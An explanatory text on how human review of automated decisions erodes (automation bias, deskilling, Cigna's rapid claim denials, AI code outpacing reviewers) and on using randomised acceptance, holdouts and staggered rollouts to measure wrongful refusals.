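An insurer should still read its appeals closely, because successful ones can help it find wrong denials that nobody contested. Suppose three patients win their appeals because the software rejected a valid billing code. The insurer can search its records for every claim it denied for the same reason. If it finds 4,000, it can pay them all without waiting for the other patients to appeal.

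## Why human reviewers can get faster while decisions get worse

Few patients appeal a denial, so an insurer that wants to avoid mistaken denials needs someone to check them before the letters go out. The check helps only if the reviewer looks closely enough to find mistakes.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 50 wrong. At first, reviewers spend six minutes on each case and catch 40 of the errors. Some months later, they spend two minutes and catch 15, so the number of errors they miss has risen from 10 to 35 a day. If they change a recommendation only when it is wrong, the dashboard shows that time per case has fallen by two thirds and agreement with the system has risen from 96% to 98.5%, both of which look like progress.

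The faster review might still be worth it. It saves about 67 hours of work a day and lets through 25 more errors. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $40, the organisation saves $2,667 a day, or about $107 for each extra error. It benefits overall if the average extra error does less than $107 of harm, but it can't check this because nobody has recorded the 25 errors.

### What a falling override rate can mean

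The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers change. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct recommendations that they change by mistake:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

In the example, f is zero, and the override rate falls from 5% × 80% = 4% to 5% × 30% = 1.5%. A better system could produce the same fall. Suppose the developers cut its errors to 19 a day and make it show the document behind each recommendation, so that a careful check takes only two minutes.

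| | At first | Later, if reviewers check less | Later, if the system has improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 50 | 50 | 19 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Time per case | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Agreement with the system | 96% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Errors passed on | 10 | 35 | 4 |

The dashboard shows only the time and agreement rows, which are identical in the last two columns. The override rate can also fall because reviewers change correct recommendations less often (a lower f), which improves decisions even if the system is no better.

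*When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (RTInsights, 2026), a consultant's opinion piece, makes a similar point about how often people verify a system's confident calls. It also argues that a more accurate system can make the problem worse, because people check less when they rarely find errors. The piece offers no data, but the effect is arithmetically possible. If a new version makes 20 errors a day instead of 50, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 30% of errors instead of 80%, then 14 errors get through each day instead of 10.

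### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for it. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning.

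| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The effect would probably be a different size in a hospital, because the study didn't use a real AI product and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. The table also compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap comes from the good advice helping.

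AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked a cancer as normal. They also spent less time looking at these cases, so some may have missed the cancer because they never examined it properly, rather than because they saw it and deferred to the AI.

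Other reviewers judge a case correctly but follow the machine's wrong advice anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, the trainees changed the patient's care to follow a wrong AI estimate. A hospital that checked only the categories would have missed these changes.

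Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first figure a person sees pulls her own estimate towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a break of two weeks, with an AI's prediction. Researchers often measure the pull of such advice like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

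If an expert first estimates 30%, the AI predicts 50% and the expert settles on 40%, the AI's prediction has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model of the same kind and found that the AI's prediction had almost as much influence as the expert's first estimate.

Averaging two estimates is sensible when they are independent and similar in quality, and the experts' overall performance improved with the AI. The harm comes when the AI is wrong and the expert can't tell. In about 7% of cases, the experts gave up an accurate estimate after seeing an inaccurate prediction, which is within the 6% to 11% range that earlier medical studies found.

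### How often bad advice does harm

Pathologists did much better in a randomised crossover trial in which they diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy got worse with the AI in 32 observations, or 0.6%, and that improvements were more common. Only 12 of the 32 involved a pathologist swapping a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Pathologists ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 93 observations, but in 81 of these their diagnosis without AI was also wrong. Agreeing with a wrong recommendation therefore doesn't prove automation bias.

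These results come from the paper that presents the model, so an independent trial would be welcome. But they don't contradict the mammogram experiment, because 0.6% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. Suppose wrong advice lowers a reader's accuracy by 60 percentage points, as it seemed to for inexperienced radiologists. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, accuracy across all cases falls by only 1.2 points. A hospital can use the figure for all cases to estimate how much harm to expect from this AI, and the larger figure to see how little protection its staff provide when the AI fails.

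People can be prone to automation bias and still benefit from AI, because the gains when the AI is right can outweigh the losses when it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-ray images, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong in more than about 74% of cases to make the readers less accurate overall.

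But average accuracy can rise while accuracy on the most important cases falls. Students in the study became 4.4 points more accurate across all images but 3.4 points less accurate on images that showed disease.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Reviewers of a good system spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. Breast screening is similar, since very few of the women screened have cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women, all of which radiologists had already read during ordinary screening. Other radiologists read them as one list, without knowing that half of the women had cancer.

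| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% | Not measured |
| List with half cancers, no AI | 81% | 67% | 21 seconds |
| Same list with AI | 75% | 86% | 13 seconds |

The second group of radiologists read the same mammograms but found a third more of the cancers and raised far more false alarms. The researchers think these radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to flag an image. A reviewer whose system is nearly always right would probably do the opposite and want more evidence before objecting. The comparison is flawed because the two groups were different people and the second could not see earlier images or patients' histories.

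The radiologists in the last row read faster but detected fewer cancers. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. But they also wrongly recalled 71 fewer healthy women, so their overall accuracy rose from 74% to 80%. A dashboard that tracked only accuracy and reading time would have shown improvement in both.

Whether this was a good trade depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. The AI had a threshold suited to ordinary screening, where it would flag few women, and the radiologists' readings moved towards the AI's. They changed 174 individual readings after seeing its output, 168 of them from suspicious to normal. A different threshold might have changed the result.

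The study also had only three radiologists, two of them among its authors, and they always read the list without AI first. AI does not always speed up reading. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the average reading time rose from 63 to 72 seconds with AI, and they could not explain the difference.

### Targets for speed

In many systems, a reviewer needs only one click to agree with the automated decision but has to write an explanation if she disagrees. If her manager sets a target of 30 cases an hour, agreeing is the easiest way to meet it.

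Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by putting a time limit on half of the images. With the time limit, the experts relied more on the AI. They did not abandon accurate estimates more often, but when they did, their new estimates were further from the truth. The AI still helped overall because it offset some of the damage the time limit did to unaided work.

The best-known case of very fast review comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, whereas at six minutes each they would have taken about 30,000.

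The system, called PxDx, compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. When the codes don't match, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Each month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

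The doctors had no medical records to check the software against, so the problem went beyond automation bias. Without the record, a doctor can't notice that a patient needed the test, however long the review takes.

The reason was cost. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often paid. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, which it estimated would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna predicted in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

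Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, did appeal after Cigna denied coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Cigna called the news coverage riddled with errors. It said that PxDx is simple code matching without AI, covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It also said that patients have already received the care, that doctors in its network should not bill them for a denied service, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. If so, many of the 300,000 denials may have delayed payment to the doctor's practice or lost it money, without leaving the patient with a bill.

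These points are relevant to the amount of harm, but they don't show that the reviews could catch mistakes. The 94% covers claims that Cigna paid, so it doesn't show how many of the rest Cigna should have paid. Cigna also didn't address the 1.2-second figure in its response.

Patients sued over the practice in a California federal court in 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether particular denials were wrong.

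### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

A reviewer who relies on software for months may also become worse at the work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to find and remove adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use such a system. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it.

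| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points after AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the fall, a hospital could easily overestimate the software's benefit. Comparing days with and without AI after its introduction suggests a gain of 2.9 points, but detection with AI was no better than detection before the introduction.

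Other explanations are possible. The centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI, which would also explain why detection with AI was below the original level. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, did not change, although these are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

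Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible for the decline. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, accept the decline but argue that doctors may be moving their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails, so they recommend regular practice without it and separate audits of work with and without AI. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

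A newer trial did not find the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but once it was removed, their adjusted rate was about the same as at the start.

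The two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, are less contradictory than they look. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, which overlaps much of the range in the Polish study. The studies also used different software and different measures of detection.

Okumura and colleagues in Japan also found no decline in unaided detection over three years and more than 4,700 matched cases. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their work, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered a single centre, and the research team included developers of the software. On the present evidence, AI can probably reduce unaided detection in some circumstances, but not in all.

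### Twice as much code for reviewers to check

Reviewers may also fall behind because software produces more work than they can check. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the main code.

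Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, so the company roughly met its goal. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

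At the start, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. In the time it had taken to handle 100, the company later handled about 310, and roughly 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number she approved without comment doubled, as if her capacity for careful review were fixed.

Human review did not get faster. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion, and reviewers wrote slightly more comments on them than on others of similar size. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human review. In the invented example, each reviewer instead checks every case in less time, but the effect on a dashboard is similar.

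Measures of quality barely moved. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) also fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence because reviewers who check less also reject less. Reverts are more informative because someone has to find a problem after the change is merged.

A flat revert rate can rule out some kinds of failure. If the new code had often broken the product within days, engineers would have reverted it and the rate would have jumped. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

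The revert rate can't rule out slower damage. Engineers tend to repair an old fault instead of reversing the change that caused it, and a security flaw that nobody has found produces no revert. Code that works but is hard to understand will slow developers down years later. The rate is also a share of all pull requests, and those have increased. He and his colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. If there were two reverts per 100 pull requests before, there would now be 2.8 per 180, so the rate would fall from 2% to about 1.6% even though reverts rose by 40%.

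Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than other work, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The study covers one company with an unlimited AI budget and many new programs. It found no proof that less human review did harm, but the available measures could not have detected most of the harm one would expect.

### Support agents who became faster and better

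Speed and quality can also improve together. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) examined 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly.

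Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains when it was out of service, so they seem to have learned from it. The opposite happened in the Polish study. The quality measures, such as the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction, can miss customers who give up, but nothing suggests that this explains the gain.

A support agent can save time on searching and typing and still read the customer's question carefully, but the invented reviewers saved time by looking less. Many tools reduce both kinds of work, so a shorter average time doesn't show which part shrank. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists estimated that AI cut the time they took to read a CT scan and write the report from 26 minutes to 13. They could copy and edit a draft report, so much of the saving may have been in the writing. The paper leaves diagnostic accuracy and safety to a separate evaluation.

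Spending less time looking is not always harmful. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* reports that AI shortened the inspection part of the examination without reducing detection by an experienced endoscopist. This result comes from one endoscopist, but it suggests that some looking is redundant.

Another difference is that the agents got more feedback than Cigna's doctors. A customer who gets a useless reply often objects at once, so the agent can correct it and learn not to trust that kind of suggestion. The doctors would seldom have heard from a patient they had wrongly refused. Agents could also compare the suggestion with the customer's own words, while the doctors had only the result of the code match.

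The last difference is the person's skill relative to the machine's. Beginners gain the most because the advice is usually better than their own judgment, which fits the support study and the Norwegian trial. They are also the least able to recognise bad advice, as the inexperienced radiologists showed. Experts have less to gain and may do slightly worse when they follow suggestions that are worse than their own judgment.

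An organisation can find out which situation it is in by asking reviewers to decide some cases before they see the recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises hospitals to record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and to examine changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. In the invented example, doing this for 50 cases a day, at six minutes each, would add a little over three hours of work. Each day's cases would contain only two or three of the system's errors, so collecting 50 or 60 errors would take about a month. The organisation would also need the right answer to each case, from a later outcome, an independent second review or a seeded case (a test case with a known answer).

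## Finding hidden harm by random assignment

An organisation can use a later outcome to judge whether a refusal was right only if it lets that outcome happen. The hypothetical card issuer can do this by accepting some payments it would normally decline. If it chooses them at random, it can also fairly measure how its refusals affect customers.

Suppose the issuer randomly picks half of the customers whose payments it is about to decline and accepts their payments instead. Apart from chance, both halves contain the same mix of heavy spenders, people about to move abroad and people whose cards a thief is using. A year later, 12.5% of the declined customers have left, compared with 10% of the accepted ones. Since the two halves differed only in the decision, the refusals caused the gap of 2.5 percentage points. Other banks' rates can't explain the gap because they attracted both halves equally,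 even though many of those who left may tick "better rates elsewhere" on the closing form and some may sincerely believe that was the reason.

Random assignment produces outcomes for cases the system would have refused. It also balances unrecorded factors, such as the employer's letter in the lending example, between the two groups. Comparing the groups exposes self-fulfilling predictions, because the organisation acts on the prediction for only one of them. Slow outcomes still take just as long to appear, and averaging still makes a large effect on a few people look small.

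### Accepting a small share of refusals

Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, has described how it does this. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat gives the example of a company that blocks every payment with a fraud score above 50. A year later it trains a new model in the same way, and the new model does much worse. Manapat attributes this to the old model's blocking, rather than to fraudsters adapting, as people often assume. The old model had blocked so much fraud that the new data no longer resembled what would happen without blocking.

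To fix this, the company still accepts every payment that scores 50 or less, but it also accepts each payment above 50 at random with a probability of 5%. It waits for disputes to arrive, then weights each accepted payment by one divided by its chance of acceptance. A payment with a 5% chance gets a weight of 20 because it represents itself and 19 similar payments that the company blocked. With a 1% chance, it would represent 100 payments. Manapat's example uses what he calls "fake numbers".

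| | Score of 50 or less | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments accepted | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent among those accepted | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Honest among those accepted | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each payment | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated fraudulent, all payments | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Estimated honest, all payments | 890,000 | 20,000 |

The model therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The last row shows that one in five payments the model would block is honest, a figure that dashboards normally lack.

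Stripe then refined the method by lowering the chance of acceptance as the score rises. In Manapat's example, a payment that scores 65 has a 20% chance, while one that scores 100 might have a one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 chance. A company might budget $10,000 a month for losses from deliberate acceptances. It learns little from accepting payments that are almost certainly fraudulent, so it spends most of the budget on payments that score near the threshold. It can also use the same weighted records to estimate how a different threshold or a new model would have performed.

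Estimates become unstable when some payments have a very small chance of being accepted. When Stripe first charted its model's performance over a rolling 90 days, the line jumped up and down. A payment accepted with a chance of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so if it turns out to be legitimate, it adds 10,000 to the estimate of wrong refusals until it leaves the 90-day window. An operator can avoid such large jumps by setting a minimum chance of acceptance, such as 1%, and paying for the extra fraud.

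People also retry declined cards, so separate payments are not independent. Manapat recommends making one random draw for each checkout session, then accepting all the attempts in it or blocking them all. He does not say how many honest payments Stripe blocks, so his talk is evidence that the method is practical but does not measure the harm.

The hypothetical issuer that declines 580 payments a day, 500 of them honest, could instead accept a random 1% of them for 100 days. It would accept about 580 payments and find that 500 were honest. Because the sample is 1% of refusals, the issuer would multiply by 100 to estimate 50,000 wrong refusals over the period. The estimate that 86% of refusals were wrong would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If each of the 80 frauds cost $300, the test would cost $24,000.

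If, to save money, the issuer never accepted suspicious payments above $500, the test would provide no information about them.

Random acceptance also helps with retraining. If the lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' example accepted even a few of the applicants it normally refuses, their repayments would contradict the model's predictions.

### How many customers a test needs

A few hundred acceptances can be enough to estimate how many refusals are wrong. It takes many more to find out how many customers leave as a result. A common rule for the number of people in each of two equal groups is:

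n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average share who leave across both groups, and d is the difference the test should detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If 15% of one group leave and 10% of the other, the rule gives 16 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 0.05², or 700 customers per group.

But the issuer doesn't know in advance which refusals are wrong, so it has to randomise all of them. If only one in five refusals was wrong and the others had no effect on loyalty, the average effect would be 1 percentage point instead of 5.

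| Customers in the test | Attrition in the two groups | Customers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrongly declined | 15% and 10% | 700 |
| All declined, half of them wrongly | 12.5% and 10% | 2,600 |
| All declined, one in five wrongly | 11% and 10% | 15,000 |
| All customers, declined or not | 10.1% and 10% | 1.4 million |

The invented issuer has only a million customers, so a test on all of them would probably miss the harm.

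The issuer can estimate the effect on wrongly declined customers by dividing the average effect by their share of the test group. If the average effect is 1 point and one in five customers was wrongly declined, the estimate is 5 points. This may be slightly too low, because the issuer also accepts some frauds during the test, and the victims may leave too.

The cost depends on how many frauds the lottery lets through. If the declined group is very large, the accepted group needs only about half the number in the table. If half of all refusals are wrong, the issuer would need roughly 1,300 acceptances, including 650 frauds, which would cost $195,000 at $300 each. This could be worthwhile for an issuer that loses $400,000 a year to wrong refusals. If one in five refusals is wrong, the issuer would need about 7,500 acceptances, including 6,000 frauds, at a cost of $1.8 million. A more accurate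 system is more expensive to test because its wrong refusals are rarer, so the test needs more acceptances and a larger share of them are frauds. It therefore makes sense to estimate the share of wrong refusals before deciding whether to measure attrition.

### Job applicants a model is unsure about

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied a related way to learn about people whom a system would normally reject. They used 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their online applications, so the company never learned how those people would have done in an interview.

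The researchers built two models. A standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of getting and accepting a job offer. An exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose the model gives one applicant a 20% chance with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another a 15% chance with an uncertainty of 6 points because it has little data on people like her. Their scores are about 24 and 27, so the second applicant gets the interview. The model learns from the result, and the bonus for people like her shrinks.

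| Who picks the applicants | Share of those picked whom the company would hire | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring model selected a very different group of candidates from the standard model, and the company would still have hired more than a quarter of the exploring model's selections. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the two models' selections over the 16 months they examined. This suggests the standard model would have passed over many good candidates because its training data included few people like them.

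The researchers, however, estimated these hiring rates from old records by reweighting applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. The model was not used to choose whom to interview. Unrecorded reasons for the recruiters' choices are a smaller problem here than usual, because recruiters chose without meeting the applicants and saw little that the researchers did not.

Li and colleagues also checked their results using the random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were more lenient than others. Among borderline applicants, the company hired 8.5% of those with high exploring scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. The gap is in the expected direction, but the standard errors are large enough that it could be due to chance.

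The records also did not show the exploring model learning over time, perhaps because it could learn only from people whom recruiters had also chosen. In a simulation where Black applicants gradually became much stronger, it detected the change sooner than the standard model did. Another weakness is that the outcome label is the company's own hiring decision. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating.

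An uncertainty bonus directs interviews to the applicants the model can learn most from, but unlike a lottery, it doesn't give them a known chance of selection, so the company can't weight the results as Stripe does. A company that wants to estimate its wrong refusals as well as improve its model still needs to choose some applicants at random.

### Holdouts that last for years

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that an organisation keeps off a system so that it can compare the group's results with everyone else's. The issuer could put 1% of customers under its old manual rules for two years and track attrition and spending in both groups. The comparison measures the effect of the whole system, including harm that no single refusal causes, such as customers shopping less because security checks are slow.

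To reduce dilution, the issuer can run the new system on the holdout and record its decisions without acting on them. It can then compare customers the system declined with holdout customers the system would have declined. It should group customers by their first actual or hypothetical decline, because a refusal may change how they use their cards afterwards.

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a holdout group of 0.5% of users who see no ads in their newsfeeds. It assigns each new user to a group by a calculation on the user's ID number, and users stay in their group for as long as they use Facebook (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). In 2022 the researchers offered 53,083 people in 13 countries money to give up Facebook for a month. The median amount people wanted was $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with ads, a difference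 small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also state that their test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18. Every null result should come with such a figure, because without it readers can't tell whether there was no harm or the test was too small to detect it. This test rules out large effects but not a loss of a dollar or two. The choice of measure also matters, since according to slides by Collis, people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, although both groups valued it about equally.

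The survey covered only people who still used Facebook at least once a month, so it could not include anyone whom ads had driven away. That would be a serious weakness in a study of lost customers. An issuer therefore has to count everyone it originally assigned to each group, not only those who remain customers. Five of the seven researchers also worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, during the study.

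In healthcare, a holdout can also supply clean data for updating a risk score, because the score has not affected the outcomes of the patients held out. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose keeping some patients' care independent of the score. A larger holdout produces a better update but leaves more people without the score's help. The researchers prove that this approach can limit growth in the total cost to a rate proportional to N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. At that rate, eight times as many patients would mean four times the total cost, or half the cost per patient.

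### What a short test misses

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at a Chinese consumer lender that shows how the length of a test affects its conclusion. Each month, the lender randomly selected 10% of newly overdue debts above about $42. An AI system telephoned half of these borrowers for the first five days, and human callers took over on day six. Human callers handled the other half from the start.

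By day five, the share of the overdue amount that the lender had collected was 12 percentage points lower in the AI group. The gap fell to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely closed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. Someone who ended the test at day 30 might have concluded that the AI calls did almost no lasting damage.

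Shortfalls caused by weekend calls or inexperienced staff largely disappeared within days, so the lasting effect seems specific to the AI. But the software dates from around 2021, and newer voice systems may do better.

Ending a test early also makes harm harder to detect. If the invented issuer's customers leave at an even rate over the year, attrition after three months will be 3.75% among the wrongly declined and 2.5% among the others. The sample size rule then gives 3,100 customers per group instead of 700. The issuer could forecast the final result with a surrogate index, but only if customers' early behaviour predicts who will leave.

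### Random start dates for branches

Sometimes an organisation can't run two systems side by side, for example because the same staff would have to use both. It can still randomise when each branch starts using the new one. Suppose a bank with 40 branches wants to introduce a new lending model in ten of them each quarter. It draws lots for the order and compares branches that have started with those that haven't. Comparing them in the same month removes the influence of anything that affects all branches, such as a rise in interest rates.

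Every branch gets the new system eventually, which makes the design easier for managers to accept. A lottery must decide which branches go first, because if keen managers could volunteer, the early branches might do better regardless of the model.

Customers of the same branch tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 people in one branch provide less information than 1,000 people spread across the country. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per branch and ρ measures how alike they are. With 1,000 refused applicants per branch and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. A test that needed 700 people per group would then need 7,700, or about eight branches per group. A test that needed 15,000 would need 165,000, or about 165 branches per group, far more than the bank has. Repeated comparisons over time can reduce these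 numbers somewhat.

The comparison also ends when the last branch starts using the system. If that happens after nine months, the bank has no untouched group left for measuring departures that take a year.

The Chinese lender phased in upgrades to its AI caller in a similar way, but randomised borrowers instead of branches. For a month at a time, it ran the old and new versions together and randomly assigned each borrower to one of them. Choi and colleagues report that, with the 2021 improvements, the AI had collected 3 percentage points more by day five. The human callers who took over on day six then collected 3 points less, because the better AI had left them the harder cases. The total hardly changed, although the AI's results alone would have shown a clear gain.

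### The ethics of deciding by lottery

A lottery treats people with the same claim differently, usually without their knowledge. Whether this is acceptable depends on what they could lose and who bears the risk. An honest cardholder benefits when the issuer accepts her suspicious payment. But if a thief is using her card, she has to dispute the charge, and Manapat notes that the merchant takes the loss. A company that runs such a test should therefore reimburse merchants for the fraud it deliberately lets through.

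Random assignment can cause harm that money can't repair. A lender that accepts doubtful applicants at random may leave some of them with debts they can't repay. A court that released defendants at random would put other people in danger without their consent.

Withholding something useful is generally harder to defend than granting it. An insurer could justify paying a random sample of the claims its software would deny, but it could not justify denying valid claims at random. A hospital should not withhold a treatment it knows to be effective just to measure a model.

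Withholding a new system from a randomly chosen group of patients is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the system helps. Those patients receive ordinary care, which may turn out to be better. Introducing the system for everyone at once is also an experiment on patients, but it has no comparison group. The justification for withholding the system weakens as evidence accumulates, so the hospital should decide in advance what result would end the test.

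Random assignment is easiest to justify near the threshold, where the organisation hardly knows which decision is right. Stripe's method concentrates its random acceptances there to save money, which also limits the harm.

Independent review is another safeguard, but companies don't always use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose that no institutional review board (a committee that checks research on people) reviewed the Facebook study. Few people would object to seeing fewer ads, but a company could use the same technique for decisions about credit or medical care.

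### Effects that spread and harms that are too rare

Random assignment measures a system's effect correctly only if the treatment of one group does not affect the other. Suppose a bank's new fraud system works so well that criminals move to other banks. Customers in the holdout then suffer less fraud too, so the comparison understates the system's benefit. Random acceptance can have the opposite problem if thieves notice that some payments the system would normally block go through, and try more often.

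A small test may also fail to predict what happens when everyone gets the same treatment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their holdout shows what happens when one person stops seeing ads, but if nobody saw them, prices and the content on Facebook might also change. Li and colleagues raise a similar doubt about hiring, since a company that finds overlooked candidates might have to compete for them if other employers used the same kind of model.

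Some harms are too rare for a randomised trial of practical size to detect. If a refusal doubled the risk of a disaster such as losing a home from one to two in 10,000, an organisation would need about 240,000 people in each group to detect the increase. A trial would almost certainly have missed the errors in Wells Fargo's mortgage tool, which affected only about 100 customers a year.

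## Finding hidden harm by audits, planted cases and linked records

An organisation that can't decide cases at random, or whose errors are too rare for a trial to detect, can still learn a lot from its past decisions.

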